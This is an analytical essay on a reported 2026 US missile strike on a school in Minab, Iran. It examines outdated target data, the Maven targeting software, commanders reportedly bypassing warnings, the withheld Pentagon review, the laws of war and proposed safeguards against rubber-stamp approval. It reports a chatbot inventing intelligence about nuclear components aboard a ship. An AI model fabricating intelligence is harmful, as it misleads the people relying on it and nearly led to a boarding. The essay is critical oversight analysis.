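The most damaging claim came from CNN in July. Its sources said the military's target-development platform contained warnings that some of the intelligence was badly out of date and needed rechecking. They said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the first version of the report, in which three sources said commanders did this for "expediency". Cohen's CNN follow-up, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the word to two sources. Both versions say the decision contributed directly to the strike.

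If this is right, somebody had good reason to doubt the entry and went ahead anyway. It would help to know how common the warnings were. The database was so neglected that they could have appeared on a large share of the target list. A commander who sees the same warning on 400 targets knows that some are probably wrong but not which ones. That would make the decision to go ahead easier to understand, though it would also have been a reason to check all 400.

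Checking the targets might not have taken long. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each site with a recent satellite image and a public map, a thousand targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 analysts. Real checks are harder, because someone has to obtain the recent image and few civilian buildings are as easy to recognise as a school with a football pitch. Still, 167 hours is far less than the thousands spent building the lists. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, although the need for surprise may have limited their choice.

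Torpey reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Across the Defense Department, the number of people doing this work had fallen by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the office that was updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. An updated list might have prevented the strike, but only if someone had found the school and added it.

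### The morning of 28 February

It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When news came at around 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran, the staff decided to send the children home and began calling their parents. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing.

Accounts differ on when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said it was about 10:45, but Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who was waiting at the front door, told the Post he had arrived at about 11:20. A blast knocked him down, and he heard two more within seconds. His sons, aged seven and eight, were killed. His account calls for some caution because a local media organisation with government ties was present during the interview, but other evidence supports the main facts. Video appears to show a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, striking a building near the school. Later reports say two Tomahawks hit the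 school itself. The Associated Press couldn't establish how many hit the school, but found that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound.

The death tolls differ as well. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, working from public sources, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total at between 157 and 168. Early Iranian state reports gave a toll of at least 175. CNN later cited state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed, but the Associated Press cites state media for a total of 168, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The prosecutor's and Airwars' counts are close to each other and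 are the most detailed.

The prosecutor's count includes 73 boys and 47 girls, and the Associated Press describes boys and girls going to separate parts of the building, though many reports call the Minab school a girls' school.

Trump first said that Iran had carried out the strike, although Iran has no Tomahawks. Israel denied any role. On 6 March, Reuters' *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike* (2026) reported that American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. According to Middle East Eye, the New York Times then reported that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Early accounts differed on why the building was a target. One person told the Post that the records listed it as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Later reports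 consistently say that the records listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

### Whether people or software made the mistake

Albergotti argued in Semafor on 18 March that people were to blame. Former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign told him that the compound would have been a deliberate target, from a list that the Americans had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. Human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, or had failed to put them in the database. AI was mostly used to help find unknown or moving targets, and the compound was neither.

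They also thought that AI would have been unlikely to make this error and might have prevented it. Software can compare thousands of images without getting bored, and even a simple internet search could have turned up the school. This argument is convincing within its limits, since a program that compared every entry with Google Maps could easily have caught the error at Minab.

But the failure to catch the original mistake is a separate problem, and fast targeting could have contributed to it. Bloomberg's sources said that striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours left less time for extra confirmation. By CSIS's estimate, the pace possible before Maven was a tenth as fast. At that pace, the staff could have spent ten times as long on each target, or a small naval site in the south might have had to wait until somebody had looked at it again. Larry Lewis, a former government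 adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. Albergotti also warned that reviewers might not keep up with the software or might give in to pressure to approve its targets.

Six months later, on 18 September, Bloomberg published an investigation that made it harder to argue that AI had nothing to do with the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described a series of preventable failures, which Torpey groups into bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Someone had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day of the campaign. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale records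 or contradictions in the intelligence, but Bloomberg couldn't establish why.

This seems to conflict with CNN's report that warnings did exist. The simplest way to reconcile them is that the warnings were in the platform where staff develop targets and didn't carry over into Maven, or that the people who saw them weren't the ones who later relied on Maven. A planner who received a ranked list without warnings could easily have assumed that somebody had checked the records. Nobody has confirmed that this happened.

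Software that adds no errors of its own can still increase the number that get through if analysts rely on it for a check it doesn't perform. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 entries are out of date and analysts working alone would find ten of them. If they stopped looking and relied on software that finds 14, six would remain. All 20 would remain if the software found none, which is roughly the situation the officials described.

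Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir's defense seems fair about the bad entry, but it is a weaker reply to the complaint about reliance, because a supplier has some influence over what users believe its product does.

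After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies, which supports the claim by Albergotti's sources that software could have helped. Users also now have more reason to expect Maven to warn them. Whether targeting becomes safer depends on how many errors the features miss and whether people keep looking for those errors.

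Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, has blamed both the institution and the pace. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also warned that checks become more necessary as the tempo of a war and the pressure to find more targets increase.

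AI does not necessarily make fewer errors overall, even if Albergotti is right that it would be unlikely to make this sort. Torpey describes a separate case in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship supposedly bound for Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot created that false intelligence itself, whereas the software at Minab passed on a false entry that people had written.

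### What is known about the people who approved it

The Minab strike is weak evidence about how AI recommendations affect the people who approve them. The site was a deliberate target from a list that people kept, and it could have been struck without Maven. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a target list. Bloomberg found that Maven did recommend the site for the first day, which qualifies this a little, but the recommendation relied on a label that people had got wrong years before.

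The case is better evidence that pressure weakens review. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to save time, and the teams that might have objected had almost disappeared. It's hard to say how often this happened, but CNN's sources said commanders also approved other strikes based on outdated intelligence. Minab came to light because so many children died, whereas a missile that hit an abandoned warehouse would probably have attracted no attention.

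The approvers have not been publicly named, and nothing public shows how they felt, how many targets they had waiting, how long they looked at this one, or whether Maven displayed a score for it. The sources used the word "expediency" to describe the commanders' motive, which the commanders haven't described themselves.

Several states of mind could explain the same conduct. A commander might have bypassed the warnings while feeling fully responsible, believing that a slower start would lead to American deaths. Another might have felt that an old entry was the intelligence agency's problem, which would be a moral buffer. A third might have approved a long list without thinking about any one site on it. The users who expected Maven to catch stale records seem to have trusted the software too much, which is automation bias. They may also have felt that checking was the machine's job, but the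 officials who described them didn't say so.

At Minab the work was spread over a database, an intelligence agency, a command staff and a private contractor, and the people involved in each could reasonably think that spotting an old record was someone else's job. This could have weakened their sense of responsibility before the strike, and it has certainly made responsibility harder to trace since.

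### The unreleased investigation

Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the strike was American. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because it was "obviously old info".

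A third stage normally follows, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered it. An official told CNN that the separate investigation the Pentagon announced in March was meant to replace this stage, and that the two couldn't run at once because the investigation had to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike. One of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead, and thought the Pentagon was in "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

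The official's explanation is reasonable for an inquiry into fault. But commanders were still using the same database to bomb Iran, and they could have learned what to look for from a prompt review. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends more on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than on whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings to the command in April. In May Cooper called the case "complex" and promised to publish the findings when the work was done. The official who spoke to CNN said the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. In late June Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Republican senators were also dissatisfied. Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and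 intelligence committees, said that Congress hadn't received enough information and expected a full report. On 13 July lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

The Associated Press contrasts this with the Defense Department's response to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Minab case was more complicated because the error involved a decade of database entries, unlike the one in Kabul. That may explain why the investigation took until April, but it hardly explains why the report stayed unpublished for months afterwards.

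On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered the plan the same day. Crust News, which also relayed it, said the report had been nearly finished for months. The report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, the same three failures officials had described in September.

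Until the report is public, nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, many of whom have an interest in where the blame falls. People at the intelligence agency might prefer to blame commanders who ignored warnings, while Central Command might prefer to blame the agency's database. Both would probably welcome some of the blame going to a contractor's software. The outdated entry and the lost note are best supported, because several newsrooms reported them and satellite images confirm what the site had become. The account of bypassed warnings comes from two or three of CNN's sources, and the claim about overreliance on Maven comes from officials who described the review to Bloomberg.

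The investigators also interviewed service members who took part in the strike. Central Command has restricted those interviews to a handful of officers, according to Cohen. The interviews could show who saw the warnings and what the people who approved the target thought others had already checked. On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had yet to release the findings.

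## Legal duties and safeguards against automatic approval

### The duty to verify a target

When a missile hits the wrong building, the legal issues include whether the building was a lawful target and whether the people behind the strike did enough to find out. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. The United States never joined the protocol, but *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the Minab strike published by the American legal site Just Security, treats the rule as customary law, which binds countries regardless of the treaties they have joined. The protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian when its use is in doubt.

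"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the information, technical means and time available. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that a commander attacking from a distance normally has to rely on other people's intelligence but must still judge how reliable it is. According to a report on NATO's bombing campaign in the former Yugoslavia, prepared for the UN tribunal on the region, commanders must also set up an effective system for evaluating intelligence and make sure their staff use the technical means they have.

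That last requirement can be a reason to use AI as well as a reason not to. A commander may have neglected a feasible precaution if their software could have found a school on a public map and they never ran the search. But Natali Gbele argues in the Völkerrechtsblog article that the duty to verify also covers the software, so commanders must assess its reliability before they rely on its output. No commander can test a platform like Maven in the middle of a war, so in practice the institution that bought it would have to do much of this work.

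A second test, the "reasonable military commander", applies mainly to proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers ask what a trained and competent commander would have decided in the same position, with the information available at the time. The test protects commanders who make reasonable mistakes, but not those who sincerely believed something without good reason.

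### Whether seconds can be enough

Article 57 sets no minimum review time, and there is a good argument that a few seconds can be enough. The duty applies to the people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and according to Just Security's analysis, the obligation to take care continues throughout the process. If a team verified a bunker yesterday, the officer approving the strike may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. When a missile is incoming, there may be only a few seconds to respond.

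But an officer with only a few seconds usually can't confirm that the earlier check took place or that its result is still true.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025), an international lawyer at Utrecht University, argues that speed and scale weaken the judgment the law requires, even when a person formally makes the decision. One example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. The law requires a commander to weigh each case, but a cutoff can reduce that to comparing two numbers. Decision-support software supplies one of the numbers, and commanders may anchor on it, adjusting too little even when new information points elsewhere. Drawing on joint work with Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, Dorsey adds that software can produce target lists so long that staff skip verification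 entirely. Dorsey also reports, from conversations with senior military lawyers, that proportionality is meant to be a difficult judgment.

The Gaza testimony about fixed limits on civilian deaths fits this account well. But cutoffs came before AI, as Dorsey acknowledges, and removing the software would leave them in place. A low cutoff can also protect civilians, because decisions on strikes above it go to someone more senior. Dorsey overstates the contrast between people and machines in claiming that such software leaves no room for uncertainty. A confidence score is meant to express uncertainty, although users may misread it.

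In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish between a shortage of time inherent in a situation and one that an army creates for itself. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. Even there, they doubt that AI would save much time, since officers would have to use some of the time saved to check its warning. In Gaza, they argue, commanders created the shortage by pressing people to keep up with the software.

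This distinction matters when judging which checks were "feasible". A commander who sets the pace of a campaign has a weak case for saying that the pace left no time to check. This isn't a settled rule, and the enemy also affects how fast a war moves. Still, asking who set the pace is a better test than counting seconds, because it separates a crew under missile attack from an officer whose long list of homes to strike could wait until the next day.

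Amoroso and colleagues also argue that an army using Lavender with a known error rate of about 10 per cent breaks the law, because it accepts the virtual certainty of attacking unlawful targets. This seems too strong, since any method, including careful human work, is virtually certain to produce some mistakes over thousands of strikes. The stronger objection is that feasible checks would have caught some of Lavender's errors, and the officers said they didn't have to make those checks.

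### How the law applies to Minab

Review time hardly matters in the legal argument over Minab, because the target was deliberate and the Americans had years to verify it. According to Just Security's analysis, the strike is hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify targets, and the failure to check was a separate violation from the attack on a civilian building. The site was fixed, nothing prevented the Americans from observing it, and its conversion to a school was visible in unclassified satellite images. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the United States "clearly" hadn't taken all feasible precautions. Gbele cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who pointed out that journalists had identified the school from public sources, so military staff could presumably have done so too.

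A defender could fairly reply that feasibility should be judged for the whole target list, not for one building in hindsight, since the planners didn't know which entry was wrong. Even so, if the earlier estimate of 167 working hours for a thousand sites is roughly right, checking them all before the war seems to have been feasible.

The American view of the law is less strict, because it requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. The dispute is then over whether it was reasonable to trust the old entry.

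Criminal liability is harder to establish. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo discusses whether calling the strike a mistake rules out criminal liability. Just Security's analysis concludes that a war crimes prosecution would generally need proof of intent and knowledge, and that a database error falls well short of this. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty to check, knew or should have known about that duty, and neglected it.

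That analysis dates from March, when there was no sign that anyone had warned the commanders. CNN's July report that they bypassed warnings makes dereliction easier to argue, because the system had apparently prompted them to check. The report is much weaker evidence of a war crime, because the warnings reportedly concerned old intelligence, and a commander can know that an entry is old without knowing that the building is a school. None of these legal tests depends on how responsible the commander felt.

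### What military rules require

Defense Secretary Hegseth has answered concerns about AI by telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The best-known American policy behind such assurances is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

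The directive covers weapons and doesn't appear to apply to a platform like Maven when it only recommends targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants the Pentagon to extend the policy to AI that will "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. The committee's list of such uses includes target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this would be a "big change".

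Extending the directive wouldn't necessarily slow target approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive never defines its phrase about human judgment, and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The analyst Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can also waive or reinterpret such directives.

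American targeting doctrine is more specific. According to Just Security's analysis, it requires current target data and expects officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than accept a database's label. This is compatible with the 2018 doctrine that made vetting optional if a command may choose whether to ask the intelligence agencies for formal vetting but must always confirm that its target is lawful. A busy staff could easily take optional vetting as permission to skip the legal check.

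British and NATO policies apply more directly to decision-support systems because they cover military AI in general. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes principles of accountability and traceability, and the British defence ministry's 2022 policy calls for human involvement appropriate to the context. Neither sets a review time or limits how many targets one person may approve.

The Pentagon's rules on civilian harm also depend on staff whose job is to raise objections and who have time to apply the rules. In 2018 Congress ordered the department to create a centre for civilian protection, and a 2022 action plan added staff and procedures across the armed forces. In a letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cite the reported cut of around 90 per cent and the department's inspector general, who found that dedicated staff had left their positions. Just Security's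 *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that the legal and policy framework remains intact on paper. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts to the reported causes of the Minab strike. Erfan's partisan headline goes further than the Bloomberg investigation it relays, but staffing cuts are a plausible cause.

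### Whether the Geneva talks would cover these tools

In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The talks would probably not cover software like Maven and Lavender. Dorsey quotes the Geneva experts' working definition as of November 2024, which describes a weapon system that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". A tool that waits for an officer to press a button falls outside that definition, however little the officer reviews. Negotiators could change the definition, or decide that an automatic approval doesn't count as intervention, but they would then need a way to tell which approvals are automatic.

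Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision-support systems to the work on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or give them no special treatment. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will. Adding these systems to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would draw on years of work on human control, but would also give governments much more to disagree about in a slow negotiation. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty, but suggest putting the same principles into national military manuals if governments can't agree on one.

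### Minimum review times and caps

Critics and engineers have proposed safeguards against automatic approval, but nobody appears to have tested them on officers reviewing realistic target files, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

A minimum review time would lock the approve button for, say, ten minutes after an officer opened an entry. Amoroso and colleagues want software to slow people down when they make high-stakes judgments. The best evidence for more time is Tatasciore and Loft's comparison of 12 and 25 seconds, but it is little help in judging whether ten minutes would be better than two.

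The delay would reduce the number of strikes less than it may seem. In a June 2026 court filing quoted in Just Security's article on civilian protection, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven workflows using xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Reviewing 2,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 333 hours. Three or four reviewers on duty at any time could do this within the same 96 hours, which would require about 11 people working eight-hour shifts. The delay is a bigger problem for moving targets, since a launcher can drive away in ten minutes. The rule would need an exception for them, and commanders in a hurry would be tempted to call every target urgent.

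A timed lock also can't ensure that the officer examines an entry, because the officer can open it, do something else and approve the target when the timer runs out.

A cap on targets per reviewer is more flexible. A limit of 48 in an eight-hour shift gives the same ten-minute average, but the officer can approve a tank in open desert in one minute and spend an hour on a family home. The cap also eases the pressure of a long queue, because the officer gains nothing by rushing once the day's allowance is nearly used up. The evidence here is also indirect, mostly Israeli officers' accounts of pressure to produce targets.

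If each reviewer's approvals are capped, the number of targets an army can approve depends on how many reviewers it has. An army that wants more strikes must train more reviewers, or it will be tempted to use people who aren't ready. Staff could also list 30 buildings as one target, as they might under any rule that counts entries. The cap could become a quota if superiors start asking why a reviewer approved only 20 targets when the limit was 48.

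### Getting an independent judgment

The software could hide its confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. This should reduce anchoring, and it might also weaken a moral buffer, because the reviewer has committed to a view before seeing a reason to agree with the software. The same method could work for assessing civilian harm if the commander estimates the number of people in a building before seeing the software's figure.

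Experiments suggest that making a judgment before seeing advice helps only under some conditions. The West Point cadets and the participants in the robot experiments all answered before receiving advice, but only the cadets, who could still see the evidence, mostly resisted bad advice. Neither study included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order mattered.

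Hiding the score would add little time beyond what a real first judgment takes. But the officer would still know that the target had passed the threshold, because only those targets enter the queue. A tired officer could enter "approve" for everything, look at the scores and change only the answers that looked risky. The officer also has to see the score eventually, because a low one is a useful warning.

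A second reviewer could help more, provided the two work independently. Suppose ten of 100 recommended targets are wrong, and each reviewer rejects half of the wrong targets and 10 per cent of the right ones. One reviewer would approve 86 targets, five of them wrong. Two independent reviewers, either of whom can veto a target, would approve about 75, two or three of them wrong. The second reviewer also doubles the working hours and removes about eight more correct targets.

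The benefit of a second reviewer disappears if both reviewers read the same mistaken file, as successive reviewers apparently did at Minab. Each reviewer may also assume that the other will catch any problem, which would make the second signature a new source of moral buffering. The army could reduce these risks by giving the second reviewer different evidence, hiding the first reviewer's answer and asking for a written reason.

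A House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would help when a chatbot invents a cargo of weapons, but it might not have helped at Minab, where the non-AI source was the outdated database. The second source's independence from the original error matters more than whether it uses AI.

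### Blocks on out-of-date intelligence

Software can block a target when the intelligence behind it is older than a set limit. This safeguard is the most directly relevant to Minab, and the Americans reportedly had a version of it. According to Harici, a Turkish news site relaying CNN's reporting, a target with outdated intelligence could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If that is right, the block worked as designed and senior officers then lifted it.

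One case can't show how well blocks work in general, and the public doesn't know how many other bad entries this block stopped. But the case exposes a weakness in the design, because the commanders who wanted a fast start to the war could waive the check that would have slowed it. A stronger version might send each override to somebody outside the command, require a reason for that particular target and keep the warning visible to everyone who handled the target afterwards. Part of the purpose of these changes would be to make approving 400 overrides take real work.

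The time the block adds depends on how neglected the database is. An army that keeps its files current would hardly notice it, but one with many outdated files would face a large backlog just before a war. Staff under pressure could clear the backlog by updating the review date without examining new evidence. The block should therefore depend on the age of the imagery or report, since a recent signature on an old photograph gives the next reviewer very little information.

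### Planted errors and logs

Planted false targets could be a safeguard as well as a test. If officers know that some entries are wrong and that they will soon hear which ones they missed, they have a reason to keep checking. Hearing about their misses would also restore some of the feedback that officers in Gaza had lost. Evidence from tasks like the teaching evaluations shows that planting works as a measurement, but it doesn't show that planting makes reviewers more careful.

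If two entries in every 100 were planted, checking them would take about 2 per cent of the review time. A planted target in a live queue might escape removal and be bombed, so planting them would be safer in exercises. Officers might also approve a doubtful entry more lightly if they thought it could be a test, which would be a new kind of moral buffer. If the fakes are easy to recognise, officers will learn to spot them without getting better at spotting real mistakes.

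Keeping logs barely slows approval. The software records how long the officer had each entry open, what they looked at and whether they rejected it. The flight-simulator research that Cummings cited suggests that logs might help if supervisors discuss them with the officers. Storing the data alone probably wouldn't help.

Supervisors who review the log should examine approvals at least as closely as rejections. Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers may take the blame if they override the software and the override goes wrong, but can blame the machine if they accept bad advice. Searching the log only for missed opportunities would make this worse, because every rejection would put an officer's career at risk. Even if supervisors also examine approvals, officers who know that their review times are measured can leave entries open longer, and those who know that their rejections are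 counted can reject a few recommendations at random.

### Letting software decide what people check

Some engineers would reduce the human checks instead. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper hosted by West Point, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff worry that in a major war AI could find thousands of targets at once, more than analysts could inspect. They propose a controller that decides, for each target, which stages people must verify, though a person always gives the final authorisation.

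The controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100, the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate. This activates four of the controller's nine rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each rule sets human involvement at minimum, moderate or maximum, which the controller scores as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the controller then averages the scores. Software performs every step before the final authorisation if the average is below 0.25, and people verify every step if it is above 0.75. If one of the four rules set involvement at minimum, two at moderate and one at maximum, the average would be 0.5, and people would step in only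 when the AI's confidence or its estimate of the danger to others failed to meet a strict limit.

The idea behind the dial is sensible. Human attention is scarce, and giving equal attention to a clear image of a tank and a blurred one of a truck would waste much of it. The dial also makes explicit how much risk a commander chose to take, so it would be harder to pretend later that the software had decided. Lowrance and colleagues also recommend that analysts regularly search imagery without AI prompts to find what the AI has missed.

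However, the design relies heavily on the confidence score. Lowrance and colleagues treat the score as a probability, but acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data. The score may still be high in those cases, and the target would then skip the checks it needs. A score for recognising an object also can't show whether the file about it is current. A classifier could correctly identify a building at Minab with 99 per cent confidence, but that score wouldn't show that the building is a school.

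The final authorisation matters more as the earlier checks disappear. An officer who receives an unverified target may assume that someone has verified it, because it looks finished. The dial could make the commander's staff feel relieved of responsibility, even as it makes the commander's responsibility clearer. Commanders are also likely to turn it up when under the most pressure. That may be right when an enemy is about to overrun their troops, but wrong on the planned first day of a campaign.

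Lowrance and colleagues proposed the controller without testing it, and one of their ideas for improving it could make rubber-stamping worse. They suggest that the controller could learn to adjust the level of human oversight based on how often people correct the AI. If reviewers approve everything, there will be no corrections, and the controller will reduce oversight.

### Software that looks for civilians

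Armies can also use AI to find reasons not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the global no-strike list, and users choose what else to include. Another Palantir application can look for signs of civilians in photos, social media posts and reports from aid workers, and an officer then confirms or rejects what it finds.

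This gives the person approving the strike new evidence, which a longer review can't do. At Minab, the no-strike list alone would have missed the school, but a search that included a public map could have found it. The search should be fast, although someone has to investigate the results. A small radius or a poor choice of data would make the check easy to pass. An officer who sees "no civilians found" may also take it as proof that none are there. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly made a similar mistake about Maven when they expected it to flag old records.

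David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations in Afghanistan, welcomes such tools for that kind of war but says he wouldn't use them to stop a Chinese invasion force on its way to Taiwan. Planners there might face tens of thousands of targets a day, and many would be ships or bunkers with no civilians nearby. That is a good reason to skip the search for civilians around a warship at sea, but not around a building in a port city. A Pentagon official told the magazine that using speed to one's advantage puts civilians at much higher risk.

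### What Congress has proposed

Just Security's article on civilian protection shows that most of the safeguards are missing from the bills senators introduced in May and June 2026. The bills mostly require human control, training, testing and records. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for extra review. Senator Mark Kelly's would preserve records of targeting decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's would require a named, accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks, so one signature could cover a very large number of strikes.

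Just Security's article points out that none of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs, or addresses the pace of AI-enabled campaigns. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise and stop the use of force, and that they be trained to question the software. It would also create a repository of failures. In July the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, which Congress typically passes in December or January. The repository would mostly record technical faults. It would probably miss cases in which an officer approved a mistaken recommendation without examining it, because the software and the approval procedure would both have worked normally.

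An amendment that Ansari (2026) drafted in June would require a report on false positives and other errors, and on whether any AI system had selected targets without a person's confirmation. The reporting on errors could produce the error rates that outsiders lack. But the Pentagon could easily give a reassuring answer about confirmation, because targets would count as confirmed even if a person had approved a thousand of them without reading the files.

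Oliverio reports that witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) lists questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Lawmakers would learn more by asking how many recommendations reviewers rejected in the first week of the war with Iran, and how many warnings about old intelligence senior officers overrode. Asking whether a human approved each strike would only invite the assurance that Cooper and Hegseth have already given.
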